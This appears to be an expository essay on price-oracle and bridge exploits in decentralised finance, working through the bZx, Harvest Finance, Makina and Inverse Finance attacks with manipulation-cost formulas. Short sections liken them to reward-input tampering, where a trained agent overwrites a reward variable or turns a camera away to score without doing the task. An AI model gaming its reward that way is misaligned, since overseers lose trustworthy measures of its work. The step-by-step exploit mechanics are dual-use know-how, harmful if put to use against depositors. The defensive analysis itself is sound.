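# Price oracle and bridge exploits compared with reward functions whose inputs an agent can alter

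## How contracts and reward functions receive facts from outside

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. Many contracts pay out according to a fact supplied from outside, such as the price of a token or whether someone has made a deposit on another blockchain. Anyone who can influence the fact can influence the payout, and since 2019 attackers have repeatedly taken money this way from contracts that ran exactly as written. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) counts 72 incidents between June 2021 and July 2026 involving bridges, the systems that carry tokens from one blockchain to another, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. Programming bugs account for a little over half of that money. In the other cases, the code worked and the attacker exploited how people had set up the bridge.

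Training AI systems by reward raises a related problem. A training program computes a score from measurements, and the system can sometimes raise its score by altering the measurements instead of doing the task. In both settings, the input can be corrupt even when the rule that uses it is sound.

### Contracts and atomic transactions

*Introduction to smart contracts*, a page on the Ethereum blockchain's website, compares a contract to a vending machine, an analogy it credits to Nick Szabo. Anyone who puts in the right money and picks a snack gets it, without needing a shop assistant's approval. A contract has its own balance, and users run it by sending transactions. By default, nobody can delete it or undo what it has done. Contracts can also call one another, so a single transaction can use an exchange, then a lender, then the exchange again.

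Such a transaction is atomic, meaning that either all its steps take effect or the blockchain cancels them all. On Solana, another blockchain, one failed instruction reverts every change the transaction made, though the sender still pays the fee. *EIP-140* (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017) specifies an Ethereum instruction that stops execution and rolls back the changes made so far. Atomicity protects ordinary users from half-finished trades. It also helps attackers, who can end a transaction with a check that cancels every step if the sequence did not make money. A failed attempt then costs little more than a fee.

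A contract can read only the state of its own blockchain. Ethereum's designers imposed this limit because thousands of computers, called nodes, each run the same contract code on the same transactions and must all get the same result. *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of one node computing 3 and another 7, which would break the agreement between them. If a contract could fetch a token's price from a website, a node that asked a second later might get a different number, and the nodes would disagree about who owned what.

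An oracle is any mechanism that supplies a contract with a fact, usually a price, that the contract does not establish itself. In the commonest arrangement somebody outside sends a transaction that writes the fact onto the chain, after which every node reads the same number. This settles what the number is. Whether the number is true is another matter, since the nodes agree only on what somebody wrote. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, describes the cost of many practical designs: they add trusted parties to a system whose builders meant it to do without them. ("DeFi" is decentralised finance, the loans, exchanges and other financial services that contracts provide in place of a bank.)

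### Lending against a price

A wrong price does the most obvious damage in lending. In a lending protocol, contracts hold a pool of tokens that some users deposit and others borrow. A borrower may be identified only by an address, and the loan can't be recovered through a court if the borrower disappears, so every borrower must first lock up collateral worth more than the loan. In June 2025 the two leading platforms, Aave and Compound, held about $25 billion and $3 billion, according to *A Theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2025).

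In *So you want to use a price oracle*, the security researcher samczsun (2020) describes a user who deposits 375 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) when the oracle reports a price of $400, so the contract values the deposit at $150,000. The contract requires $1.50 of collateral for each dollar of debt, so the user can borrow up to $100,000. Other lenders set different limits; the lending protocol Morpho gives the example of a loan that becomes unsafe when the debt reaches 86 per cent of the collateral's value. If the price of the collateral falls far enough, anyone may act as a liquidator by repaying part of the debt and taking some of the collateral at a discount.

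This whole arrangement depends on the $400. Bartoletti and Lipparini built a mathematical model of lending in which the oracle is a function that assigns a positive price to each token. They proved that deposits, loans, repayments and liquidations don't change the total net worth of all users, and that only a price update does. They also proved that someone who can move prices for a while has two ways to profit. One is to inflate the collateral's price and borrow more than the rules should allow. The other is to push honest borrowers below the safety line and collect their collateral at the liquidator's discount.

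In samczsun's example, the attacker inflates the collateral's reported price. Suppose the oracle briefly reports $1,733.33 per ETH. The same 375 ETH now supports a loan of $433,333. When the price returns to $400, the collateral is worth $150,000 again, and the attacker has no reason to repay the loan. By defaulting, the attacker gains about $283,000, minus the cost of moving the price, and the depositors bear the loss.

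### Where a price comes from

The most convenient source of a price is another contract on the same chain. An automated market maker (AMM) is a contract that trades two or more tokens from a shared pool at a price set by a formula over the pool's reserves. A trader who buys ETH with dollars puts dollars into the pool and takes ETH out. This makes ETH scarcer in the pool, so the next buyer pays more. The documentation for Uniswap, the best-known exchange of this type, states that the larger a trade is relative to the pool, the further it moves the price.

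A pool's spot price is the price it shows at this moment. It is usually about right because arbitrageurs remove price differences between markets by buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, for a profit. But they can act only between transactions, so within one atomic transaction a single trader can push the price up, use the inflated price elsewhere, and then reverse the trade. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance, puts the cost of moving an instantaneous AMM price near zero and advises against using it as an oracle at all.

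Moving the price of a deep pool still takes a lot of money, but only briefly, and a flash loan can supply it. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same atomic transaction. On Aave, the borrower's contract requests an amount, the lending pool sends it, the borrower's code uses it, and the pool then collects the amount plus a fee. If the full sum is not there, the whole transaction reverts, including the loan, so the lender does not need collateral. Aave's fee starts at 0.05 per cent, and at that rate borrowing $10 million costs $5,000. Anyone who already had $10 million could exploit the weakness in spot prices without a flash loan, but flash loans made the attack available to people without that much money.

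One remedy is to use a time-weighted average price (TWAP), which averages a pool's price over a fixed window and weights each price by how long it lasted. Uniswap's *Oracles* describes a version in which each pool contract records its price at the start of every block (a batch of transactions that the nodes add to the chain together), before anyone trades in that block. The contract multiplies this price by the number of seconds it lasted and adds the result to a running total. To get an hourly average, another contract reads the total at the start and end of the hour and divides the difference by the length of the hour. A price that existed only in the middle of a transaction never enters the total, so an attacker has to leave the pool mispriced from one block to the next, when arbitrageurs can trade against it at the attacker's expense. The cost of the attack rises roughly in proportion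 to both the money in the pool and the length of the window. But the average lags behind the current price, and samczsun warns that it may respond too slowly when the market moves fast.

The other common source is a set of signed reports from outside. Chainlink (2022), the largest supplier, describes its system as several layers of averaging. Data firms collect prices from many exchanges and weight them by trading volume. Each Chainlink node takes the median of the prices from several of these firms and signs it. A contract on the chain verifies the signatures and stores the median of the nodes' figures, provided at least two thirds of the nodes have contributed. A single wrong report hardly shifts a median, and according to Chainlink an attacker would have to corrupt at least half of the nodes that respond. According to Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*, the network updates the stored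 price when the outside price has moved by more than a set percentage or when a set time has passed, whichever comes first.

A signature shows who sent a report, but not whether the figure in it is accurate. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists ways to corrupt data firms without touching the blockchain, using stolen access keys or hijacked internet routes. A feed from outside the blockchain may also depend on prices set on it. In December 2019 a trader bought large amounts of a token called MKR on Uniswap and found that its price also moved on Synthetix, a derivatives platform with an off-chain price feed. samczsun infers that the feed used the Uniswap price, and that the pool had too little liquidity for arbitrageurs to correct the price in time. Adding reporters does not help much if they all get their prices from the same market.

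### The path of a bridge message

A bridge releases or creates tokens on one blockchain when it receives evidence of an event on another. The usual design locks the original token in a contract on the first chain and issues a copy on the second. When the holder wants to redeem the copy, the bridge destroys it and unlocks the original. The contract on the second chain cannot read the first, for the same reason that it cannot read a website. Ahmadvand and colleagues note that it must rely on someone to report what happened there. A bridge is therefore also an oracle, and the fact it supplies is that a deposit took place.

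A user who wants to move 10 tokens to a second chain deposits them with the bridge's contract on the first chain, which records the deposit. An attester is a party whose signature the bridge accepts as evidence that an event happened; projects also call such parties validators, guardians or verifier networks. The attester runs servers that monitor the first chain, usually through RPC nodes, which are servers that provide data about a blockchain's state. Once the RPC nodes have returned the deposit and enough time has passed that a reversal is very unlikely, the attester signs a statement describing the deposit. Someone submits the signed statement to the contract on the second chain, which releases 10 tokens if enough of the signatures match its list of authorised signers.

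LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes this path for one widely used system, in which each token's owner chooses how many attesters must agree. The receiving contract checks signatures but not the deposit itself, so it cannot detect whether the RPC nodes returned false data or whether the deposit exists. One bad message can also cause losses well beyond a single user's transfer. Ahmadvand and colleagues point out that when copies of a token on several chains are backed by the same locked originals, a failure on any one of those chains can drain the backing for all of them.

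### Rewards computed from measurements

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a separate rule, the reward function, uses measurements from the task to compute a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. For example, engineers who want a robot to clear a table might point a camera at the tabletop, have software count the objects in the picture, and give more reward the fewer it finds. The robot can then earn a high reward either by putting the objects in a box or by knocking the camera round to face the wall.

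Many agents train in a simulator, where the reward function needs no camera because it can read the program's variables. To reward a simulated creature for walking, the reward function can look up the variable that stores the creature's distance from the start. This number is exact, and it measures walking as long as only walking changes it. If the agent can also run commands on the same computer, it may be able to replace the number with a larger one, which raises the reward while the creature stands still. Both examples are reward-input tampering, which means raising reward by changing the measurements the reward function reads, without achieving what they were meant to measure. The agent doesn't have to intend this. If it stumbles on such an action during training, the training procedure reinforces it like any other rewarded action.

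### Who can change the input, and how it goes wrong

The same questions apply to a lending contract, a bridge and a reward function: who can change the input, how much money or effort that takes, and whether that person gains from the change. A spot price is a poor input because anyone can change it, a flash loan makes doing so cheap, and the person who moves the price can also borrow against it. A useful measure here is the cost of manipulation, the smallest loss an attacker must bear to move an oracle's reported price by a given factor. It counts loss rather than capital because an attacker may need $50 million for a few seconds and get nearly all of it back.

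A price error is an attack, not an accident, when the person who profits from it also caused it. In June 2019, one of the sources behind Synthetix's prices reported the Korean won at 1,000 times its true rate, and a trading bot made more than $1 billion in paper profit before its owner agreed to return the money for a bounty. According to samczsun, the source had malfunctioned, and the trader was the first to profit from the error but had not caused it. Better error handling would have dealt with that malfunction, but stopping someone who can produce such errors on demand and profit from them takes more.

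Inputs that attackers control go wrong in three ways, and the fix for one seldom works for another. In one, the report is true but the attacker has moved the value it describes. When the pool in the lending example shows $1,733.33, ETH does trade there at that price for an instant, so neither checking signatures nor adding honest reporters will catch the attack. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers a similar case outside blockchains, in which carbon markets pay landowners according to sensor readings of the carbon in their soil. Drying out the site shifts the readings, so even sensors that haven't been tampered with misrepresent the amount of carbon. If every sensor shifts by the same amount, the manipulation looks identical to a real rise in carbon. Using different types of sensors exposes it, because they respond to moisture by different amounts.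 For a token price, the obvious defence is to make the value expensive to move.

In other cases, the contract pays because a forged report of an event that never happened passes its check. This can happen because the check is faulty. A bug in the Wormhole bridge let an attacker create funds without valid signatures, although every signer's key was safe. It can also happen when the check works but the forger has the real keys. The Ronin bridge required five of nine signatures to release funds, and the attacker held five keys. Ahmadvand and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the code did what its developers intended. A code audit could in principle have found the bug at Wormhole, but Ronin's code worked as intended.

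Finally, an attacker can deceive an honest reporter. The keys are safe and the contract correctly verifies a genuine signature, but the attester has signed something false because the information it received was false. Securing the keys doesn't prevent this. In April 2026 attackers altered the RPC nodes that the attester for KelpDAO's bridge relied on, and the bridge released tokens worth about $292 million. Ahmadvand and colleagues found seven bridge attacks in which someone fed the signers a forged event, with losses of $318 million, nearly all of it from KelpDAO. Attacks with enough stolen signing keys to approve a release were more common and caused much larger losses, with eleven cases totaling $1.1 billion.

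The two reward examples fit this scheme only roughly. An agent that overwrites the distance variable forges a report in a system that does not check reports. The robot that turns the camera to the wall is harder to classify, because the camera accurately shows what is in front of it. The software that counts objects corresponds to the honest reporter, but it produces the wrong result from the image.

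## Harvest Finance and the current price in a trading pool

For the most common kind of trading pool, a short formula gives how much money a trader needs to change the spot price and how much of that money the trader loses. A lender that relies on this price can lose far more than an attacker spends to move it, as the lending platform bZx did in February 2020. Harvest Finance, an investment service, lost more than bZx that October, even though it limited how far a price could move.

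### What it costs to move the price

Suppose a constant-product pool holds x ETH and y USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Leaving fees aside, the contract accepts a trade only if the product of the two reserves, xy, stays the same. A trader who takes out dx ETH must therefore put in dy USDC such that (x − dx)(y + dy) = xy. For very small trades this reduces to dy/dx = y/x, so the price of one ETH is y/x USDC.

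Suppose a trader wants to multiply that price by r. The reserves must still multiply to k, but their ratio must be r times what it was, so the USDC reserve must grow to y√r and the ETH reserve must shrink to x/√r. The trader therefore pays y(√r − 1) USDC and receives x(1 − 1/√r) ETH. At the true price, that ETH is worth only y(1 − 1/√r) USDC, so a trader who keeps it loses y(√r + 1/√r − 2) USDC. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) uses this expression as the cost of manipulating a single pool, assuming the pool starts at the true price.

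In a pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, the price of ETH is 2,000 USDC. If someone buys ETH there with another 2,000,000 USDC, the USDC reserve doubles, so the ETH reserve must halve, and the buyer receives 500 ETH. The price is now 4,000,000 divided by 500, or 8,000 USDC, four times what it was. The buyer has paid 4,000 USDC each for ETH worth 2,000, and would lose 1,000,000 USDC by keeping it.

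An attacker who immediately sells the 500 ETH back recovers the 2,000,000 USDC minus fees, which total less than 10,000 USDC if the pool charges 0.3 per cent a trade. The attacker therefore loses the million USDC only if they have to leave the price distorted until arbitrageurs correct it, and can avoid nearly all of that loss by restoring the price in the same atomic transaction.

A lending contract could take its ETH price from this pool and lend up to 75 per cent of the collateral's value. The attacker buys 400 ETH elsewhere for 800,000 USDC, quadruples the pool's price and deposits the 400 ETH as collateral. The contract values them at 3.2 million USDC instead of 0.8 million and lends 2.4 million. The attacker then sells the 500 ETH back to the pool and abandons the collateral. The profit before fees is 2.4 million minus the 0.8 million spent on the collateral, or 1.6 million USDC. The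 attacker needs 2.8 million USDC to start, and a flash loan of that size from Aave costs 1,400 USDC.

Defaulting pays only if the attacker has raised the price by more than a third. At the true price, the 400 ETH support a loan of 600,000 USDC, and a borrower would rather repay that than give up collateral worth 800,000. Bartoletti and Lipparini proved the general condition for the reverse attack, in which the attacker lowers the price of the token to be borrowed. That price must fall below the token's true value multiplied by the loan ratio. There is always some distortion large enough to work.

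The table shows the example pool as the attacker moves its price further. The last column is the loan against 400 ETH minus the true value of that ETH.

| Price multiplied by | USDC spent | ETH bought | Loss from keeping the ETH bought | Gain from the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 309,000 | 134 | 41,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 828,000 | 293 | 243,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 |
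| 9 | 4,000,000 | 667 | 2,667,000 | 4,600,000 |

The gain rises linearly with r, while for large distortions the loss rises only about as fast as √r. Müller and colleagues calculate that each further step in price costs the most when the price has tripled, and less after that. So once an attack is profitable, a larger distortion is usually more profitable, until the lender has nothing left to lend. They propose that manipulation should cost far more than an attacker could gain from the false price. The lender in the example fails this test even if the attacker has to bear the whole loss. A pool ten times as deep would raise that loss tenfold, which would protect this lender if the attacker could not reverse the trade. If the attacker can reverse it, the extra depth mainly raises the fees and the size of the flash loan.

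### The two attacks on bZx

The first prominent attacks of this kind hit bZx, a platform for lending and for trading with borrowed money, on 15 and 18 February 2020. In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues reconstructed both attacks from blockchain records.

In the first attack, the attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH and used 1,300 of it to open a leveraged position on bZx, which added its lenders' money. To fill the position, bZx spent 5,638 ETH on WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin, in a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818 ETH. Spending about twice the pool's ETH reserve multiplied the pool's price by nine, in line with the formula. On average, bZx paid about 110 ETH for each WBTC, when the market price was about 37. The attacker had meanwhile borrowed 112 WBTC from another lender, Compound, and sold them into the inflated pool.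 Over the next two days, the attacker bought back the WBTC to repay Compound, leaving a profit of 1,194 ETH, about $350,000.

bZx traded at the distorted price itself rather than relying on it as a measure of value, so strictly speaking no oracle failed here. Its contracts contained a check that would have cancelled any trade that left the account with negative equity, but according to Qin and colleagues, the contracts did not invoke it properly.

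The second attack was an undercollateralised loan like the one in the example. The token this time was sUSD, a dollar token issued by Synthetix, and bZx took its price from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker spent 900 borrowed ETH on sUSD at these exchanges, which cut the price of one ETH from 268 sUSD to 106 on Uniswap and 108 on Kyber. The attacker then bought much more sUSD from Synthetix, where the price had not moved, put up all the sUSD as collateral on bZx, and borrowed 6,799 ETH against it. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker kept 2,381 ETH.

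Qin and colleagues estimate that bZx's lenders lost 2,700 ETH, 319 ETH more than the attacker gained. The difference matches what the attacker overpaid for sUSD on Uniswap and Kyber, so it is the cost of manipulation in a real attack. In the researchers' reconstruction, the attacker never reversed those purchases and used the overpriced sUSD as collateral along with the rest. The attack was very profitable even after this full cost, because the exchanges that supplied the price were small compared with the loans that depended on it.

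The attacker could have taken more. No other trade can occur between the steps, so anyone who knows the state of the contracts can calculate the result of each step beforehand. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the most profitable amounts and found them in about 13 milliseconds. When they replayed the second attack with these amounts on a local copy of the blockchain, it yielded 6,262 ETH. That version needed more computation than Ethereum allowed in a block in February 2020, but a smaller version still yielded 4,167 ETH.

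### How Harvest Finance priced its shares

Harvest Finance ran vaults, which are contracts that pool deposits of one token, invest them in other protocols and pass on the returns. Turley's *Harvest Finance Grapples to Make Users Whole After ~$34M Hack* explains that depositors received tokens that represented shares. A share was worth the value of the vault's assets divided by the number of shares. The vaults for USDC and USDT, another dollar token, had invested in the "Y pool", a pool of dollar tokens on the exchange Curve. To price a share, Harvest calculated the value of its stake in that pool from the pool's state at that moment. The Curve pool therefore served as a price oracle, although nobody had labelled it one.

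In July 2020, samczsun had already reported a similar bug to Yearn, which also ran vaults. A new Yearn vault valued its stake in a trading pool by the tokens it could withdraw at that instant, and a large swap could inflate this value for the length of a transaction.

Curve designed its pools for tokens that should be worth the same. Instead of the constant-product formula, it uses one that keeps their prices nearly equal until one token becomes scarce. A trade of a given size moves the price much less in a well-balanced Curve pool than in a constant-product pool with the same reserves, so the calculations in the table above do not apply to Curve. But a large trade still moves the price somewhat, and the opposite trade moves it back.

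The attack began at 02:53 UTC on 26 October 2020. According to the security firm ImmuneBytes, the attacker used a fresh address with 10 ETH that had come through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from. ImmuneBytes and Chain Bulletin's *Harvest Finance Exploit Explained, Team Announces Plan Of Action* give the figures for one cycle against the USDC vault:

1. The attacker took flash loans of 50 million USDC and about 18 million USDT from Uniswap.
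2. The attacker swapped about 17 million USDT for USDC in the Y pool. USDC became scarcer there and therefore dearer, so the vault's stake in the pool was worth less when counted in USDC. The share price fell by about 1 per cent.
3. The attacker deposited USDC in the vault at 0.9713 USDC a share, and so received more shares than the money should have bought.
4. The attacker swapped USDC back into USDT, which restored the pool's prices and with them the vault's share price.
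5. The attacker withdrew the deposit at the restored share price, repaid the loans and kept what was left.

(samczsun's summary has the attacker pushing the price of USDC down. A swap from USDT into USDC pushes it up, and it was the share price that fell.)

A deposit of 50 million USDC at 0.9713 buys about 51.5 million shares. If the share price then recovers by 1 per cent, those shares are worth about 50.5 million USDC, a gain of half a million from a single transaction. Rekt's *Harvest Finance* gives similar figures for a cycle against the USDT vault, in which the attacker put in 60.6 million and took out 61.1 million. The money came from the other depositors, because each share the attacker bought too cheaply reduced the amount for which they could redeem their own.

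The attacker then repeated the cycle. CoinGeek counts 17 rounds against the USDC vault and 13 against the USDT vault, while Rekt counts 32 in seven minutes. Harvest's page, *fUSDC/fUSDT Economic Attack Oct 26 2020*, puts the first user complaints at around 03:30, about half an hour after the attack started.

### Why the 3 per cent check did not help

Harvest had anticipated that someone might distort the pool, so its contracts included a check to cancel any transaction if the price had deviated by more than 3 per cent. The attacker's swap lowered the share price by only about 1 per cent, which did not trigger the check. Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities*, a guide to oracle mistakes from the security firm Sigma Prime, also attributes the loss to repeated cycles that got past the check.

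The check tested each operation separately, and nothing added up the deviations across operations. A 1 per cent error is harmless if it happens once, on an ordinary deposit, and is as likely to favour the depositor as the vault. The attacker could repeat the error, choose its direction each time, and make the deposit large enough that 1 per cent was a lot of money.

A tighter limit would have reduced the damage without removing the flaw. On a deposit of $50 million, every tenth of a per cent of distortion is worth $50,000. A limit of 0.5 per cent would still have let the attacker take up to $250,000 a cycle before fees, and the attacker could have run more cycles. The attack is unprofitable only when the permitted distortion earns less than the fees on the swaps and the loan, and a limit that tight would probably also block honest users whenever the market was slightly volatile.

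samczsun suggests a different kind of protection, a delay of as little as one block between entering and leaving. The attacker would then have had to hold the shares after the transaction ended, with no flash loan to pay for them. To leave the deposit price distorted as well would have meant leaving the pool open to arbitrageurs. The drawback is that other contracts could no longer enter and leave a vault in one step. samczsun also warns that an attacker might pay the producers of blocks to keep arbitrageurs out in the meantime.

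### What the attacker took and what depositors lost

Reports of the attack give two totals. Harvest's incident page puts the amount drained at $24 million, which CoinGeek breaks down into 13 million USDC and 11 million USDT. The Block's *DeFi protocol Harvest Finance exploited, attacker drained $33.8M and then returned $2.5M* and Turley give $33.8 million, and samczsun puts the loss at over $33 million. The Block and Turley present the larger figure as the amount the attacker took, but it fits better as the depositors' loss, with $24 million as the attacker's take.

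Attackers normally gain less than their victims lose. In the first bZx attack, the lenders lost 2,331 ETH and the attacker gained 1,194 ETH. Part of the difference was available to arbitrageurs, and Qin and colleagues calculate that they could have made a profit of about $286,000 from the distorted Uniswap pool. At Harvest, the difference of about $10 million presumably went to arbitrageurs and to the other investors in the Curve pool, who collect fees on every swap.

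The attacker sent back about $2.5 million. Depositors in the two vaults were left with a loss of about 13.5 per cent, according to Chain Bulletin's *The Harvest Finance Exploit* (2020). Three days after the attack, about 70 per cent of the votes cast favoured giving them an IOU token that Harvest would repay from future income. Harvest called the event an "economic attack" and also said, "We made an engineering mistake, we own up to it." It increased its reward from $100,000 to $1 million for help in recovering the money.

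### The same flaw at Makina in 2026

More than five years later, on 20 January 2026, an attacker took 1,299 ETH, worth about $4.13 million (first reported as $5 million), by manipulating the share price of Makina, a protocol that manages investments on the blockchain. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* traces the theft to readings from Curve pools, which Makina used to value its assets, and Verichains' *Analyzing the $4M Makina Finance Exploit* also names the reliance on Curve's spot price as the cause. The attacker distorted the readings with a flash loan of 280 million USDC, according to The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026). QuillAudits' *Makina's $4M Exploit (Explained)* reports that Makina's contracts then overstated its assets, the share price rose, and the attacker took the profit out of a pool that traded Makina's dollar token, DUSD, against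 USDC, all in one transaction. The Harvest attacker had instead pushed the share price down in order to buy cheaply.

Makina had commissioned six audits, but Rekt's *Makina* found that the scope document for one explicitly excluded losses from manipulated oracle prices and pools. Anyone could trigger an update of the share price, and Makina neither averaged the readings over time nor waited before using them. Its users fared better than Harvest's. Makina recovered more than $3.65 million, and QuillAudits reports that 89 per cent of users got all their money back within a week.

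### Were flash loans the cause?

All these attackers used flash loans. Rekt partly blames the loans for the Harvest attack, remarking that developers and even security firms were not used to considering what flash loans could do to their code. The Harvest attacker needed $68 million for each cycle and apparently began with 10 ETH, a few thousand dollars at the time. Very few people could have raised that much money without a flash loan, and most of those who could had a reputation to lose and would have been easy to trace.

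Still, someone who had $68 million could have carried out the same steps at hardly any risk and saved the loan fee. Other attacks needed much less money. In the second bZx attack, the attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH but spent only 4,418, or roughly $1.2 million. In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020), a shorter account of their work on the blog Hacking Distributed, Qin and colleagues add that more capital would not have raised the return on either bZx attack, because the platforms' limited liquidity capped the gains. They call flash loans "merely a mechanism that accelerates these attacks". Bartoletti and Lipparini's proof supports this, since their model contains no flash loans, only an adversary with enough money to move a price.

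The attacks were possible because Harvest took its share price from a figure that a depositor could move and then restore within one transaction. Even if flash loans had not existed in 2020, Harvest's vaults would have sold shares too cheaply to anyone rich enough to distort the Curve pool. If depositors had been unable to manipulate the share price this way, the attacker would have gained nothing by this method, however much they borrowed. Flash loans do help explain why attacks came so soon and so often.

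Qin and colleagues ask in a blog post whether exchanges should refuse trades funded by flash loans, or refuse tokens that were not at the trader's address one block earlier. Either rule would shut out attackers without capital, but it would also block harmless uses such as arbitrage, and a rich attacker could get round it by holding the tokens in advance. They also suggest that exchanges should stop any single transaction from moving the price it pays by more than 100 per cent. This limit would have stopped the first bZx attack, which moved the price by 200 per cent, but not the Harvest attack, which relied on moves of about 1 per cent.

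Attackers also use flash loans without manipulating prices. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on research that attributes 55 per cent of losses in flash loan attacks to faults in the protocols' own logic and finds that attackers have been moving away from oracle manipulation.

Attackers can also manipulate oracles without flash loans. Mango Markets, on the Solana blockchain, is the best-known victim. In September 2026, Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain, lost about $3.5 million this way. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes how the attacker set up a pool with very little money in it. The pool's price for Nostra's own token, NSTR, appears to have entered the data feed that Nostra used. The oracle blended this price with an accurate one instead of rejecting it, and within eleven minutes its price was roughly 8,306 times the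 token's real value. By one reconstruction, the collateral behind the $3.5 million loan was worth about $421. A ban on flash loans would not have prevented the attack, and a delay of one block probably would not have either, because the attack did not have to finish within a single transaction.

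## Inverse Finance and prices averaged over time

The Harvest attacker could reverse each swap before any other trader could react. A time-weighted average price removes that option. Inverse Finance, a lending project on Ethereum, used such an average and still lost about $15 million in April 2022. Its average covered too short a period, but even a long average can be cheaper to distort than its length suggests.

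### Computing the average

The pool keeps a running total, C, of price multiplied by time, so the average price between times t1 and t2 is (C2 − C1)/(t2 − t1). Only the price at the end of each block counts toward C, so a trade reversed within one transaction does not affect C.

Ethereum now adds a block every 12 seconds, so a window of 1,800 seconds covers 150 blocks. If ETH stays at 2,000 USDC throughout, C grows by 3.6 million. If an attacker leaves the price at 302,000 USDC for one block, C grows by 1,788 × 2,000 plus 12 × 302,000, which is 7.2 million, and the average doubles to 4,000 USDC.

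To multiply an average price over N blocks by R while distorting m of those blocks equally, an attacker must multiply the pool's price by 1 + (R − 1)N/m in each of the m blocks. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) gives the example of doubling a 100-block average by raising the price to 101 times its true level for one block.

### One spike or a long siege

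When a distorted block ends, arbitrageurs sell ETH into the pool until the price returns to normal, and they keep what the attacker overpaid. Each distorted block therefore costs the attacker the single-pool loss from the Harvest section, y(√q + 1/√q − 2), where y is the pool's USDC reserve and q is the factor by which its price has risen. The table shows the total loss from doubling a 150-block average, in multiples of y. The last two columns use a geometric mean, explained below.

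| Blocks distorted | Price factor, arithmetic mean | Loss, arithmetic mean | Price factor, geometric mean | Loss, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 10.4 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 3.8 × 10²² |
| 10 | 16 | 22.5 | 32,768 | 1,790 |
| 50 | 4 | 25.0 | 8 | 59.1 |
| 75 | 3 | 23.2 | 4 | 37.5 |
| 150 | 2 | 18.2 | 2 | 18.2 |

With an arithmetic mean, the cheapest attack is a single large price spike. In a pool with 2,000,000 USDC, the attacker needs 22.6 million USDC for the spike and loses 20.7 million of it, while keeping the price doubled in every block loses 36.4 million. The spike is the cheaper way to double any average over more than about 33 blocks, because once the price has tripled, each further increase of the same size costs less than the one before.

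*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) was the first paper to describe this single-block attack. The cost of holding the price up throughout the window grows in proportion to the window's length, and people had assumed that this was true of manipulation in general. The cost of a spike grows only with about the square root of the length. Lengthening the window from 30 minutes to two hours raises the loss in the example from 10.4 times the reserve to 22.6 times.

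These figures assume a constant-product pool without fees, a constant true price, and arbitrageurs who fully correct the pool at the start of every block. The last assumption matters most. If nobody corrects the price for ten blocks, the attacker pays for the distortion once and it lasts for all ten. The attacker then needs to raise the price to only sixteen times its true value, and the loss falls to 2.25 times the reserve. Slow correction is most likely for small tokens that few people trade.

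Uniswap v3 averages the logarithms of prices, which gives a geometric mean. Multiplying the price by q in m of N blocks multiplies this mean by only q^(m/N), so raising the mean by a factor R requires q = R^(N/m). As the table shows, this makes a brief spike impractical. The cheapest attack is to hold the price for the whole window, which costs the same as it would against an arithmetic mean.

In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) calculated how much an attacker would need to move a 30-minute geometric mean price by 20 per cent in Uniswap's large USDC–ETH pool. An attacker who distorted a single block would have to raise the price more than 700 billion-fold, which would take a swap of 709 billion USDC. Distorting two blocks would take $978 million. Much of the difference comes from liquidity that some investors leave at prices extremely far from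 the market price. They calculate that adding about $1.2 million of this liquidity would make the single-block attack some $360 billion more expensive.

### The attack on Inverse Finance

Inverse Finance ran a lending market called Anchor, which accepted Inverse's own token, INV, as collateral. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) points out that Chainlink had no price feed for INV. Chainlink's node operators have little reason to cover minor tokens. Anchor instead used an oracle called Keep3r, which averaged prices from SushiSwap, an exchange whose pools work like Uniswap v2's.

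On 2 April 2022 the attacker withdrew 901 ETH, about $3 million, from Tornado Cash, according to CoinDesk's *DeFi Lender Inverse Finance Exploited for $15.6M* (2022). Beosin's *The Analysis of Inverse Finance’s Price Manipulation Attack* (2022) lists purchases of 374 INV for 300 ETH (0.80 ETH a token) and 1,372 INV for 200 ETH (0.15 ETH a token). Rekt's *Inverse Finance* puts the fair value of all this INV at $644,000, or about 0.11 ETH a token, so the attacker paid roughly seven times the fair price in the first purchase.

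That overpayment makes it possible to estimate the size of the pool. In a constant-product pool, a buyer who multiplies the price by r pays on average √r times the starting price. Paying seven times the fair price therefore means that the pool's price rose about fiftyfold, and 0xreentrant, in *Price Oracle Attacks Will Get You Rekt, P.1*, also reports a rise of nearly 50 times. If the whole 300 ETH went through one pool, that pool held only about 50 ETH beforehand, or $160,000. Patb (2022), in *INV Price Manipulation Incident*, which is Inverse's own account, confirms that liquidity on SushiSwap was light compared with Coinbase. (It names the INV–DOLA pool in some places and the INV–ETH pool in others, DOLA being Inverse's dollar token.)

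The high price had to last until the end of the block. If arbitrageurs had noticed the purchase in time, they could have sold INV into the pool right after it, and the attacker would have lost most of the overpayment for nothing. Patb reports that the attacker hid the real transaction with a series of spam transactions, which removed the usual opportunities for arbitrage. Nobody traded on the price difference between SushiSwap and Coinbase either.

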